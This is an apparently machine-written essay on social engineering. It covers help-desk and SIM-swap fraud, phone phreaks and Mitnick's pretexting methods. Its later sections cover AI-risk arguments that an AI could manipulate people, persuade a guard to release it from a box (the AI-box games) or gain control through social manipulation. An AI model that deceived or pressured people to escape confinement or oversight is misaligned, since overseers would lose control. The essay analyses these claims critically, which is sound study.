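# Social engineering by AI: whether a capable system could work through people instead of hacking machines

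## What social engineering is and what is claimed about AI

An attacker who wants to get into a company's network can search its software for a flaw and write code that exploits it, or phone the help desk, pose as an employee who has forgotten a password, and ask for a new one. The phone call is an example of social engineering, which means getting a person to give access, information or help through deception, persuasion or pressure. Exploiting the flaw is technical intrusion, which means entering a computer system through errors in its software or configuration, without needing anyone's cooperation. AI models can now write fluent messages and hold conversations, which raises the question of how much social engineering they could do. The most far-reaching claim is that a sufficiently capable AI could cause enormous harm this way without ever breaking into a computer itself.

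In July 2025 Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a set of calls that Clorox says cost it $380 million (The Record, *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*). Clorox alleges that a caller asked for an employee's password in August 2023 and that the agent reset it without checking who was calling. In the same series of calls, the agent allegedly also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) and changed the phone number that received the codes. "Cognizant handed the credentials right over," Clorox's lawyers wrote, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Cognizant replied that it had provided a narrow help-desk service, had done so reasonably, and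 did not manage Clorox's security.

Official definitions of social engineering differ in how much they cover. The narrowest definition in NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers only attempts to trick someone into revealing information such as a password. An international standard quoted in SNIA's *social engineering*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association, adds getting people to perform actions, and Open Risk Manual's *Social Engineering* also includes intimidation, blackmail and threats. The broader sense suits AI better because software can't do physical tasks itself, so its plan may depend on getting someone to plug in a device or sign for a parcel.

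A pretext is the false identity and story that make a request seem normal, like the employee with the forgotten password. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to many people. These are typically emails that pose as a trusted organisation and, as NIST's *phishing* describes, ask for personal information or lead to a counterfeit website. Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for one chosen person, and voice phishing is social engineering by telephone or voice call. An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. A chatbot can draft a phishing email for a criminal to send, while an agent with an email account could also look up the recipient, send the message and answer the reply.

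An AI might get people's help through persuasion, deception, manipulation, payment or threats. Persuasion can consist only of giving good reasons. Deception creates a false belief. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses such as loneliness or panic. Payment and threats can work even on people who haven't been deceived. A courier whom an AI agent hires openly may know who the customer is, and a blackmailed employee usually knows that the request is wrong. A defence against one method can be useless against another. For example, a help desk that calls back on the number in the staff directory will catch a stranger posing as an employee, but not a real employee who has taken a bribe.

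### The steps of an attack

*Social Engineering Attack Framework* (Mouton, Malan and colleagues, 2014) divides social engineering into six stages, building on a simpler cycle from the former hacker Kevin Mitnick. For most purposes five steps are enough: the attacker learns about the target, builds a pretext, makes contact, makes the request, and uses what the target gave.

*Information Security Technology?...Don't Rely on It* (Winkler and Dealy, 1995) shows what each step requires. It describes tests in which the authors' team attacked large financial institutions with senior officers' permission but without other staff knowing. The paper combines several tests into one account, in which the testers could gather information only by telephone, had four person-days, and finished in under three days.

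Learning about the target takes sources and patience. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) lists useful information, including job titles, schedules, organisational structure, in-house jargon, business partners and the names of new employees, few of which are secret. Winkler and Dealy's team began with library databases and an annual report, then found out from the mail room which two internal numbers staff quoted when ordering. Criminals still work like this. Scattered Spider, a group that extorts large companies, often spreads its deception over several phone calls. According to the FBI and CISA advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), the group uses the early calls to learn what a help desk requires before it will reset a password.

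The pretext then has to fit what the target already believes. According to *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023), a pretext mixes true and false parts, and the false parts must look consistent with those the target will accept as true. A wholly unfamiliar story invites scrutiny, so the attacker needs some accurate details and a role in which the request would be ordinary. In the 1995 tests, callers who wanted passwords posed as computer staff giving new employees a security briefing.

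An attacker needs a way to contact people and must choose the right person. The testers avoided the computer department, whose staff would know how valuable a password was, and targeted employees in their first week. An attacker must also improvise during a live call. When one office's answering machine gave an absent employee's name, the caller told the next person who picked up that this colleague normally supplied the information.

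The request has to be for something that the target has the power to grant and that seems too small to refuse. In Winkler and Dealy's case, most of the calls were requests for one minor item, such as an employee number or a copy of the telephone directory. These items helped the caller get more because the company treated an employee number as proof of identity, so a caller could get a number from one person and give it to the next who asked for it.

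Mouton and colleagues argue that getting a password out of a person is social engineering, but that the last step, logging in with it, is not, since no human is involved. Logging in isn't technical intrusion either, because it exploits no flaw. Winkler and Dealy's team had orders to stop before logging in, although they had collected passwords and modem numbers that together would have let them bypass the company's firewall. What follows a login is often more technical. The FBI and CISA report that after a reset, Scattered Spider's members install remote-access tools, look for more credentials, copy data and sometimes encrypt the victim's servers. An attacker who gets in by talking may therefore still need considerable skill with computers, or an accomplice who has it.

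### Why people comply

Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, drew seven principles from hundreds of scams that a BBC television series had staged on members of the public. Four of them explain most of what happens on a help-desk call. People learn from childhood to obey apparent authority, and they like to help. Under time pressure they rely on rules of thumb instead of weighing the evidence. They also relax when others seem to be taking the same risk, which is why street swindlers plant accomplices in the crowd and online fraudsters run sock puppets, fake accounts that pose as independent people. The other three principles are distraction, the victim's needs and desires, and the victim's own dishonesty, which keeps people from going to the police. Stajano and Wilson concede that a television show is not a controlled experiment, but their list overlaps heavily with one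 that the psychologist Robert Cialdini compiled from salespeople's techniques. They also reject the idea that victims are unusually gullible. The same habits make ordinary cooperation possible, and a company whose staff challenged every request would get little done.

Authority is the most common persuasion principle in accounts of actual attacks. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* split 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers into single interactions, and found authority in considerably more of them than any other principle. Attackers chose which stories to tell, so the count shows what they like to use and is little evidence of how often authority works. They also frequently invoke someone else's authority. *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* found authority among the most common principles in voice phishing, but callers rarely claimed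 to have power over the victim themselves. One of Winkler and Dealy's callers did something similar, telling a clerk that a very senior executive was upset about an overdue list. The clerk had to imagine the executive's anger, and could relieve it by helping.

Experiments that vary one element at a time are rarer. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues used an automatic dialler to call 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, randomly assigned to ten groups of 300. Recorded messages asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered any digit, unless they later said that the call had not convinced them. Messages that claimed to come from the tax authority possibly tricked 3 people out of 600, compared with 39 out of 600 for messages about pay or a bonus from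 an invented university pay office.

Those two sets of calls also showed different area codes, which makes them harder to compare. Among the study's calls that used the same local area code and the same synthetic voice, a threatened tax lawsuit possibly tricked 6 people of 300, and a threat to withhold pay possibly tricked 21 of 300. This fits the point about pretexts, since a story from the target's own workplace worked better than a more frightening one from outside it. Whether a message offered a reward or made a threat made no detectable difference. The paper's abstract names faked caller ID as the key factor, but chance could explain the gap between calls that showed the pay office's name on the phone's display (31 of 300) and calls that did not (21 of 300). The overall rate, 111 people of 3,000, understates how persuasive the calls were, since most of them reached an answering machine.

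### Three claims about AI

People who worry about AI and social engineering often make quite different claims, and evidence for one claim tends to be used to support another.

The weak claim is that AI makes the deceptions criminals already practise cheaper, better or more frequent. An early version appears in *Security in IS and social engineering* (2024), a French overview which argued that AI can help in every phase of an attack and opens such attacks to many more people. Testing the claim requires comparing AI-written messages with human-written ones sent to similar people, or the cost of each successful fraud before and after criminals adopted AI. Figures for actual crime are also needed, because laboratory results show what a tool can do but not whether anyone uses it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found limited evidence of malicious actors manipulating people with AI, according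 to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. This finding is hard to interpret because a victim deceived by a well-written email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it.

The middle claim is that an AI agent can, by itself, get past a defence by deceiving a person. A single well-documented case would show that this is possible, though not how often it happens. The agent would have to choose its messages and handle the replies with no human steering it. The target would have to be unaware of the test and have both a reason and the authority to refuse. The agent would also have to get past a real defence, such as an identity check or a review before new code goes into a program. Getting somebody to answer an email would not be enough. If a researcher told the agent to deceive the target, the case would not show whether agents would do so unasked.

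The weak claim could be true even if the middle one is false. Suppose AI halves the cost of phishing for a criminal gang. The gang still picks the victims, takes over when a reply is suspicious, and moves the money. An agent may not yet be able to do those parts, and a study of click rates would not test whether it can.

The strong claim is that a sufficiently capable AI could cause a very large harm by getting people to do most or all of the work. Its supporters reason that such a system would find the right people and the right words for each step. Nobody can test this directly, so evidence would have to come from testing whether an AI can direct many people over months, get them to do skilled work as well as routine favours, and keep them from comparing notes or reporting it. Failures by present models are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because a defender can answer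 that the model was not capable enough. Defenders therefore need to specify which capability would be sufficient.

A proven case of the middle claim would not settle this. Most phishing campaigns need only one of many people to comply, so 111 out of 3,000 is more than enough. A large harm carried out through people may require filling every one of several specific roles. For example, a plan might have twenty roles, with each person approached going along with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If nobody can be replaced, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the planner can try up to three people for each role, the chance of filling any one role rises to 0.999, and the plan's chance of success rises to about 98 percent.

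The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is mostly about how much a refusal sets the attacker back. In the companies that Winkler and Dealy tested, an employee who became suspicious had no way to alert the others, and Winkler and Dealy thought that being caught would only have taught the attackers what to avoid. At Arizona State, the journalism school noticed the scam calls less than three hours after they began and soon emailed a warning to its own staff. The warning reached less than 2 percent of the people on the call list, and the calls continued.

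## How phone hackers got in by deceiving people

Phone phreaks were hobbyists, pranksters and petty fraudsters who explored and manipulated the American telephone network, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. Their most famous trick was playing tones into a handset to control the network's switching equipment. Phreaks were already deceiving employees before the phone companies closed that hole, although later phone hackers became famous for this kind of deception.

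### Controlling the network with tones

AT&T, whose Bell System then dominated American telephone service, automated long-distance calls in the 1950s and 1960s. Its exchanges sent one another instructions as audible tones over the same lines that carried callers' voices. A caller who produced the right tones could therefore send instructions to an exchange.

Ron Rosenbaum's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, a 1971 Esquire article that Nieman Storyboard republished with his comments, explains how this worked. A long-distance line carried a steady tone of 2,600 hertz (cycles per second) whenever it was idle. A phreak in New Orleans might start by dialling a toll-free number in Los Angeles, which the New Orleans exchange logged as a free call. The phreak then played 2,600 hertz into the phone. This had the same effect in Los Angeles as New Orleans hanging up, so the exchange there stopped ringing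 the toll-free number. When the tone ended, the Los Angeles exchange treated the line as newly in use and waited for digits. The phreak sent them with a blue box, a device that made a different pair of tones for each digit, such as 900 and 1,300 hertz for a five. Los Angeles then connected the call to New York or anywhere else, while the billing record in New Orleans showed only a toll-free call.

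*Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) recounts how the Bell System published the secret itself. Its technical journal printed something close to a step-by-step guide, and an educational film included the exact tones. Callers did not have to match them exactly, because the equipment accepted tones up to 30 hertz off. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, could whistle 2,600 hertz. John Draper took the name Captain Crunch from a toy whistle that came with a breakfast cereal and made the same tone.

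A blue-box maker whom Rosenbaum calls Al Gilbertson pointed out that a human operator could tell Engressia's whistle from the real tone, but the switching equipment could not. Gilbertson thought the network became easier to attack as AT&T took people out of it. His view contradicts the common saying that people are the weakest link in security.

Gilbertson also predicted that AT&T would need a few billion dollars and twenty years to fix the problem, because the flaw was in the design of the whole network. The fix was to send the instructions over a separate channel that customers' phones could not reach. Most of the American and Western European network worked this way by the 1980s, so a tone played into a handset could no longer control it.

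### Deceiving employees at the same time

Rosenbaum was in the room when a sixteen-year-old phreak, whom he calls Randy, phoned a switchman (an exchange technician) in Detroit. The phone company there had shut down two loop-arounds, pairs of test numbers that let two people talk for free if each dialled one number of a pair. Randy, who could sound like a man of forty, said that he was working on the board in Tulsa and that his tests showed the loop as busy. He told the switchman where to find the circuit, down to its position on the frame, and which setting to change. The switchman made the change, and the phreaks put the numbers back on their list. Randy's pretext consisted almost entirely of technical detail, and he used it to get the switchman to change the equipment rather than reveal a secret.

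Some attacks needed both tones and deception. Certain operators could plug into a customer's line to check whether it was really in use. According to Rosenbaum, phreaks sent tones to reach one of these operators, said they were switchmen from another area testing the equipment, and could then listen to other people's calls. Draper said that his own equipment was powerful enough to reach the line without an operator, while phreaks with weaker equipment relied on the lie.

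Many phreaks impersonated phone company employees and technicians, according to RSA Conference's review of Phil Lapsley's history of phreaking. Dark Reading's *It's an easy hop, skip, and jump from phone phreaking* describes early phreaks who tapped into a line on a pole and called the operator, pretending to be repairing it. Bruggeman mentions phreaks who played a recording of coins dropping into a payphone to convince the operator that they had paid. This trick is hard to classify because the phreak used a machine to deceive a person.

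Phreaks also learned a lot from the company without lying. When Engressia was eight, he phoned an exchange to ask why his whistling cut off recorded messages, and someone there tried to explain. As an adult he asked for tours of exchanges, saying truthfully that he was a blind student interested in telephones. Phreaks learned from a recorded company news line, about a week in advance, when a Vancouver circuit they used for conference calls would disappear. Others read technical journals they had pulled out of the rubbish. A patient listener could pick up the staff's jargon and procedures from these sources, which made a lie to the next employee more convincing.

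The phone company used deception too. Engressia, who wanted to work for AT&T, reported some faulty lines, and a suspicious switchman passed his name to security. An agent posing as a student switchman then joined him on a tour of an exchange, led him around by the arm, gave him a lift home and asked about blue boxes. Although Engressia was an expert on the phone system, he fell for the agent's friendly pretext and talked freely. The company monitored his line, recorded an illegal call and had him arrested.

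When separate signalling made the blue box useless, phreaks lost one of the two methods they had been using together. By then many of them had become interested in computers, which they could reach by telephone if they knew the modem's number. An employee might reveal that number, a user name or the name of a system over the phone, so phreaks could easily use deception against the new targets too.

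### Headley, Buchwald and Mitnick

Three Americans who became known for deceiving employees in the late 1970s and the 1980s also had considerable technical knowledge or worked with people who did.

Susan Headley, who went by Susy Thunder, called her method psychological subversion. Boing Boing (2022), drawing on a profile by Claire L. Evans, describes how she used it to get near musicians. She worked the switchboard at an answering service, where she got unlisted numbers and learned where musicians and record executives would be. She found out from record sleeves which agencies represented her favourite bands, then called concert venues posing as an employee of one of those agencies. Apart from her identity, nearly everything she said in these calls was true. She later got into the phone company Pacific Bell's systems with Kevin Mitnick and Lewis De Payne, and also searched phone companies'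 rubbish for manuals.

Headley gave evidence against Mitnick and De Payne in the early 1980s in exchange for immunity, so KCRW's *Phone ‘phreakers’ in 1980s LA* is only partly right when it says that few people have heard of her because she never got caught. Her case shows that depending on accomplices is a weakness in a plan because they can testify.

Dave Buchwald, a leader of the hacker group Legion of Doom, was a teenager in the 1980s. By reputation, he could get phone company employees anywhere in the United States to do tasks that gave him access to internal computer systems, including those for testing and repairing lines. With this access he could monitor conversations. He was also the lead author of a set of hacking tools, so he did not rely on deception alone. His reputation doesn't show how often employees refused him.

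Mitnick gave the most detailed account when he testified at the US Senate's request on 2 March 2000. He had pleaded guilty to computer and wire fraud and had left prison a few weeks earlier. In the hearing record, *Cyber Attack* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2000), he describes how he got confidential taxpayer information from the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration some time before 1992.

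He began by calling employees to learn the name of the computer system that held the records and the commands staff typed to look someone up. Knowing these let him talk like someone who worked there, though neither seems very secret or is much use to a person without access to the system.

Next he called other employees and said he was a colleague whose computer wasn't working. This explained why he knew the commands but needed somebody else to enter them, and it made the request seem like an ordinary favour.

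Mitnick got the information by having the employees enter the commands for him. They had permission to look up these records, so the system would have responded as usual. Mitnick stressed that he had never touched a computer. A firewall could not have stopped him, since only real employees at their own desks were using the system. An employee might have stopped him by insisting on calling him back at a number from the staff directory, but he told the senators that someone who controlled the telephone exchange could redirect the return call to himself.

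### What Mitnick told the Senate

Mitnick said that he first tried to get into any system by deceiving someone over the telephone, and that this worked so well that "I rarely had to go towards a technical attack". He said he once called Motorola on an impulse as he left work in Denver. By the time he got home 15 to 20 minutes later, he had persuaded someone at the company to send the source code for one of its mobile phones to a server in Colorado.

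People who quote this sentence often leave out the rest of the testimony, in which Mitnick gave technical skill a much larger role. In his opening statement to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, he said that his success had depended on weaknesses in computers and networks as well as on social engineering. He also blamed software makers for selling products with security flaws, and said even his sophisticated techniques had relied on those flaws.

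His plan for attacking a computer with a modem combined the two. He would first deceive someone into revealing the modem's number, which was the only step that required him to talk to anyone. Then he would take control of the telephone exchange that handled the number and redirect it to a fake login page. The page would capture passwords as people typed them, including passwords that changed every minute.

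Deception also helped Mitnick become a better technical attacker. He said he collected source code and information about security flaws so that he could get into any system he chose. Some of the companies' code was only a trophy that he never read.

Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether most hacking worked by manipulating employees. Mitnick answered that most of his own did, but that he thought most other hackers exploited flaws in software, because anyone with a modem could download a ready-made program for doing so. So even in 2000 he didn't claim that deception was the usual way in. (How common it is today is a separate question, which depends on breach statistics.)

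Mitnick said that he had got into every system he had targeted except one, a home computer in England. Its only user was its owner, an expert who had discovered flaws in a widely used operating system. Mitnick also had no control over British Telecom, the owner's phone company. He concluded that a system is easier to get into when more people have access to it. In an organisation with thousands of employees, a caller who fails to deceive one person can try another.

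### A test that companies agreed to

Mitnick's stories are hard to check, and he chose which ones to tell. Winkler and Dealy's paper on authorised telephone tests is a useful comparison because it describes the calls in order.

| Caller posed as | Person called | What the caller obtained |
|---|---|---|
| A public relations employee | An executive's secretary | The executive's employee number |
| An auditor | The same secretary | The number of the executive's cost centre |
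| The executive | The office that distributes directories | The company telephone directory, sent by courier to a supposed subcontractor |
| A human resources employee who had reached the wrong person | Dozens of employees | Their employee numbers |
| An assistant to a very senior executive | The office for new employees | The names of everyone who had started that week |
| Computer support staff | New employees | User names, passwords and details of the systems they used |

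The testers also needed a way to connect to the company's computers. They found its modem numbers by calling the help desk and by running a program that dials many numbers and records which ones reach a modem. In a later attack, they got a company to give them a computer account of their own, and employees sent them software for a supposedly secure connection.

This is better evidence than a hacker's memoir, since the testers had permission and no crime to boast about, but it doesn't show how often such calls succeed. Winkler and Dealy say everything in their combined account happened more than once, but they do not count the calls that failed. They worked for a contractor that ran such tests, and they recommend that every security assessment include one. Their testers had trained in the US intelligence community and knew a lot about computer security, so an ordinary caller might have done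 worse. But Winkler and Dealy expected a real attacker to take weeks or months instead of days, to visit the offices and perhaps to get a job there.

### Blagging

Deceiving phone companies also became a business. Mitnick told the senators that anyone could hire a private investigator to get tax and Social Security records, and that the investigators' sources either had illegitimate access to the computers or were insiders who took bribes. Investigators also sold telephone records. According to Dark Reading, it emerged in 2006 that investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard had posed as its board members to get their call records, and the chairman lost her position as a result.

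In Britain, getting private information by deception is called blagging, and it played a part in the voicemail hacking scandal. The *News of the World*, a Sunday newspaper, paid a private investigator named Glenn Mulcaire to hack the voicemail of celebrities, politicians and members of the royal household. Mobile customers could hear their messages from another phone by entering a PIN, and many had never changed the default, a flaw in the networks' setup that could be exploited without talking to anyone. If a customer had chosen a new PIN, Mulcaire could call the network, pose as an employee and have the PIN reset. A judge jailed him and the paper's royal editor, Clive Goodman, in January 2007. The *News of the World* closed in July 2011, after *The Guardian* reported that the paper had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl.

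The voicemail's owner had no chance to notice anything suspicious because Mulcaire spoke to the phone company instead. A customer could choose a good PIN and still have their voicemail hacked because an employee wanted to be helpful.

### SIM swapping

In SIM swapping, an attacker calls the victim's mobile carrier, poses as the victim and asks the carrier to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker already has. From then on the victim's calls and texts go to the attacker, including the codes that banks and websites send to confirm a customer's identity. Criminals have used this to empty bank accounts and steal cryptocurrency.

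In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how well five American carriers check such callers. The Princeton University researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used the phones for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, their research assistants called customer service about all 50 accounts, said the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to switch to a new one. The imaginary attacker knew only the victim's name and phone number. When a representative asked for anything else, the assistants said they had forgotten it or gave a wrong answer, unless it was something such an attacker could have found out or arranged.

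All ten attempts at each of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon succeeded, as PhoneArena also reported. At the two smaller carriers, Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers answered no security questions correctly, but representatives moved the number six times at Tracfone and three times at US Mobile. In total, 39 of the 50 attempts succeeded, or 78 percent.

The callers did not have to be persuasive. Lee and colleagues gave them a fixed script and had them use no social engineering tactics beyond persisting after a wrong answer. The three large carriers failed mainly because of their rules, which accepted details of a recent payment or recent calls as proof of identity, although an outsider could make a payment to the account or call the victim. A caller who had failed several questions could also get through by answering one correctly. At the smaller carriers, some representatives skipped the check,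 and their computers did not prevent this. Other representatives helped the caller. One at AT&T revealed the month of a payment and then said whether the caller's guesses at the day were getting closer.

These results weaken the idea that an attacker needs to be exceptionally persuasive. They also suggest that ordinary measures can solve much of the problem, since a company can change the questions it asks and program its computers to refuse a swap until the caller has passed. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

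Of the more than 140 websites that the researchers examined, 17 let an attacker who controlled a user's phone number take over that user's account without the password. Nine of the 17 had still not fixed the problem when the paper came out, although the researchers had warned them.

Jessica Rosenworcel, then head of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, cited the study as finding that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed. Lee and colleagues quote this on their website, but the claim is broader than their data support. The figure describes their own calls about prepaid accounts, and they found tentative signs that some carriers checked customers with monthly contracts more strictly. Their accounts also had no real owner who might notice that the phone had lost service and complain. The regulator adopted stricter rules for carriers in November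 2023, so the 2019 success rate is not a good estimate of today's rate.

### Failed calls, inside knowledge and the size of the harm

Apart from such tests, most of the evidence comes from the attackers, who liked to boast. Draper would deny that he still broke the rules and then demonstrate how he did it. Rosenbaum could not verify Gilbertson's claim to have secretly taken over part of a large institution's computer, although he says an internal phone company memo later confirmed that his article was accurate. Successful deceptions are also more likely to be recorded. Hackers who gave up after a week of refusals probably never testified to the Senate, and a clerk who hangs up on a stranger has no reason to write it down.

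Mitnick's record of one failure is also less impressive than it sounds because he counted systems, not calls. If a caller deceives only one employee in twenty, and the employees' decisions are independent, calling 60 of them gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If one success is enough to get in, the caller would get into almost every large organisation while failing on almost every call. A high success rate against organisations therefore doesn't show that any particular person is easy to deceive, which matters for a plan that needs one specific person to agree.

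Even with deception, these attackers also needed technical knowledge. Randy had to know how the Detroit exchange was laid out. O'Reilly's *The Direct Attack*, a chapter from Mitnick's book on social engineering, presents a single phone call as the simplest way to get an unlisted number. But the caller first had to know that the phone company had an office called the Mechanized Line Assignment Center, and know its private number. Modern AI models have been trained on far more technical documentation than any phreak read, so this requirement may limit them less. A company's unpublished details would still be hard to get, and a caller might have to extract them from employees one at a time.

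Several of these people were eventually caught. A switchman's suspicion led to Engressia's arrest, and Mitnick served 59 months after an informant, he said, drew him back into hacking. But Mitnick said he had 20 years of experience getting around security, so the threat of arrest did not stop him for long. That threat might restrain software even less, since police cannot jail a program, although they can arrest whoever runs it and companies can close its accounts.

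The harm was serious but far smaller than the strong claim requires. Rosenbaum says the phone company's memo put its losses from phreaking at $50 million a year. The introduction to Mitnick's *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, an edited version of the hearing published by PBS, mentions estimates that his intrusions cost companies nearly $300 million. The most alarming possibility in Rosenbaum's article was that a few phreaks could tie up the entire national telephone network using tones, without deceiving anybody. Draper claimed three could do it, and Gilbertson thought it might take a few more.

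The requests were also small. The Detroit switchman changed a setting, the tax employees looked up a record, and the mobile carriers' representatives moved a phone number to another SIM card. Each task was routine and took minutes, and the employee had no reason to think it would hurt anyone. None of them had to do difficult work for a stranger over several months, or keep going after learning what the work was for.

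## The argument that a capable AI would not need to hack

Writers on AI risk predicted that a machine could persuade people to release it about twenty years before AI models could hold a convincing conversation. They were mostly responding to a proposal called boxing, in which an AI runs on isolated hardware and communicates only with a few chosen people. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a wiki entry from a forum that hosted much of this debate, lists two challenges: stopping the AI from interacting with the world, and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out. Cutting the network cable helps with the first, but the AI can still try to persuade anyone who reads what it writes.

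The same reasoning applies to people who aren't guarding anything. Several authors have contributed to the argument, though none of them states it in exactly this form:

1. People control what an AI would need in order to act in the world, such as access, money, laboratories and authority.
2. Text and speech can influence people to use that control on someone else's behalf.
3. Skill at influencing people grows with general capability, so a sufficiently capable AI would be much better at it than any human.
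4. An AI works fast and can run as many copies, so it can try many people at once.
5. Therefore an AI that can only exchange words with people could still act in the world, without breaking into any computer.

The phone hackers' record supports the first two premises, at least for small favours. The argument depends most on the third premise. An AI as persuasive as Kevin Mitnick would presumably get what Mitnick got, which was mostly records, passwords and source code. A very large harm would take bigger favours, such as a year of a biologist's work, or a guard's decision to break the one rule of the job. An AI could get these by being far more persuasive than any human. It could also use its speed and copies to search for the few people who would agree anyway, but searching doesn't help when only one particular person can grant the request. The texts behind this argument don't settle the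 empirical question of whether persuasion levels off, however clever the persuader.

The list also leaves out an assumption, which is that the people who refuse don't get the AI stopped.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept meeting people who thought a guard could always refuse to release a confined AI. On a 2002 web page, he describes the bet he offered them. He would play the AI and they would play the guard, or gatekeeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If the guard had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay. He played only with people who advocated confining AI, known as boxing, and said they couldn't imagine how even a vastly smarter AI would persuade them.

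Nathan Russell played the guard in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played it that July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out, according to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* Accounts of the stakes differ. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, describes a game in which the guard bet $20 against nothing and paid up. The 2002 page is closer to the events and is probably right that the money would have gone to the guard.

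The players had agreed on only two rules beforehand, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game and said he had followed it voluntarily in both. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but can't offer the guard anything real, such as $100 after the game, or threaten the guard outside the game. The guard has to decide to let the AI out. Tricking the guard into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does persuading the guard to accept something that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as a blueprint for a manufacturing device.

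The guard must keep talking until the time is up, but may argue illogically, step out of character or simply refuse to be persuaded. If the guard demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both then treat the cure as real. The AI player also decides the result of any test the guard runs on the AI. The guard has the power and the right to release the AI without anyone else's approval, and can't consult friends or a committee. If the players disagree about the rules, the guard decides.

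Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. His reason has some merit, since the AI player would have chosen a different argument for a different guard. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from knowing why the guards gave in. They may have come to believe that release was right, been tired, or thought that losing would draw useful attention to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

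Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering thousands of dollars if he could win. The guards in these games seemed curious rather than certain that they could resist. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His overall record is three wins in five games. Even if the five guards had been a random sample of people, which they weren't, that result would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent.

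Other people's attempts mostly failed. A forum member called Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013 but concluded that winning was much easier than most people assume. Tuxedage's follow-up, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports two wins, but in one of them Tuxedage played the guard and kept the AI in the box. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI, and a guard called SoundLogic let it out. Another forum member read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which is more checking than Yudkowsky's games received. By the end of September, Tuxedage had lost two more games. Tuxedage knew of almost no other AI wins among a great many games, and advised guards that they should win by default.

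A reader later asked SoundLogic whether releasing the AI had been the right decision. After some thought, SoundLogic said no, and described having wanted to let the AI out for quite a while before that feeling passed. That is long enough for an AI to get out if the guard's word opens a real box immediately, but if release takes a week and a second confirmation, the guard has to stay convinced after the conversation ends. The games couldn't test this because, under Yudkowsky's rules, when a guard asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed and carry on talking.

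### What a game between two people can show

In the games, a human being persuaded Russell and McFadzean in an evening, for no money, after both had said that nothing could persuade them. People's confidence that they could resist is therefore poor evidence that they would. This also applies to help-desk staff and bank clerks, who are rarely as well prepared for an attempt as someone who has agreed to play a guard.

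Supporters of the argument often go further and reason that if Yudkowsky could win three games out of five, a much more capable AI would win nearly always. This would follow if the AI's cleverness were the only difference between the games and a real box, but the guard's reasons for refusing also differ. A guard who releases a fictional AI loses $10 and perhaps some pride, while a real guard would believe that many lives might depend on the answer. The guards also came from a small community whose members take unusual arguments about AI seriously. Some readers of Tuxedage's post suspected that most people would be harder to persuade because they wouldn't engage with the argument.

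Other differences worked against the AI player. A human playing the AI can't produce a real cure or proof, pay, or carry out a threat, and has only a few hours, while a real AI might have months. Nobody knows whether these handicaps outweigh the effect of the low stakes, so the games provide very little evidence about how often a real AI would succeed.

Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested that outsiders question the guard in public before each game. The answers would at least have shown how firm the guard's views were. Publishing the logs would have helped more, but the players had made secrecy a condition.

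### From one guard to many helpers

In the games, the AI must win over one suspicious person who knows what it is, but in most later scenarios it can choose among millions of people, many of whom don't know they are dealing with an AI.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the book's sixth chapter lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Social manipulation would let the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards doing what it wants. Bostrom also argues that an AI with only some of these skills might use them to acquire the rest. For example, an AI that was good at AI research could make itself good at dealing with people.

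Bostrom says an AI has a superpower at a task only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at that task. An AI that skilled at manipulation would get past any guard almost by definition, so the question is whether greater intelligence leads to such skill. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's case starts from the power that humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis pointed out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over how the mouse lives.

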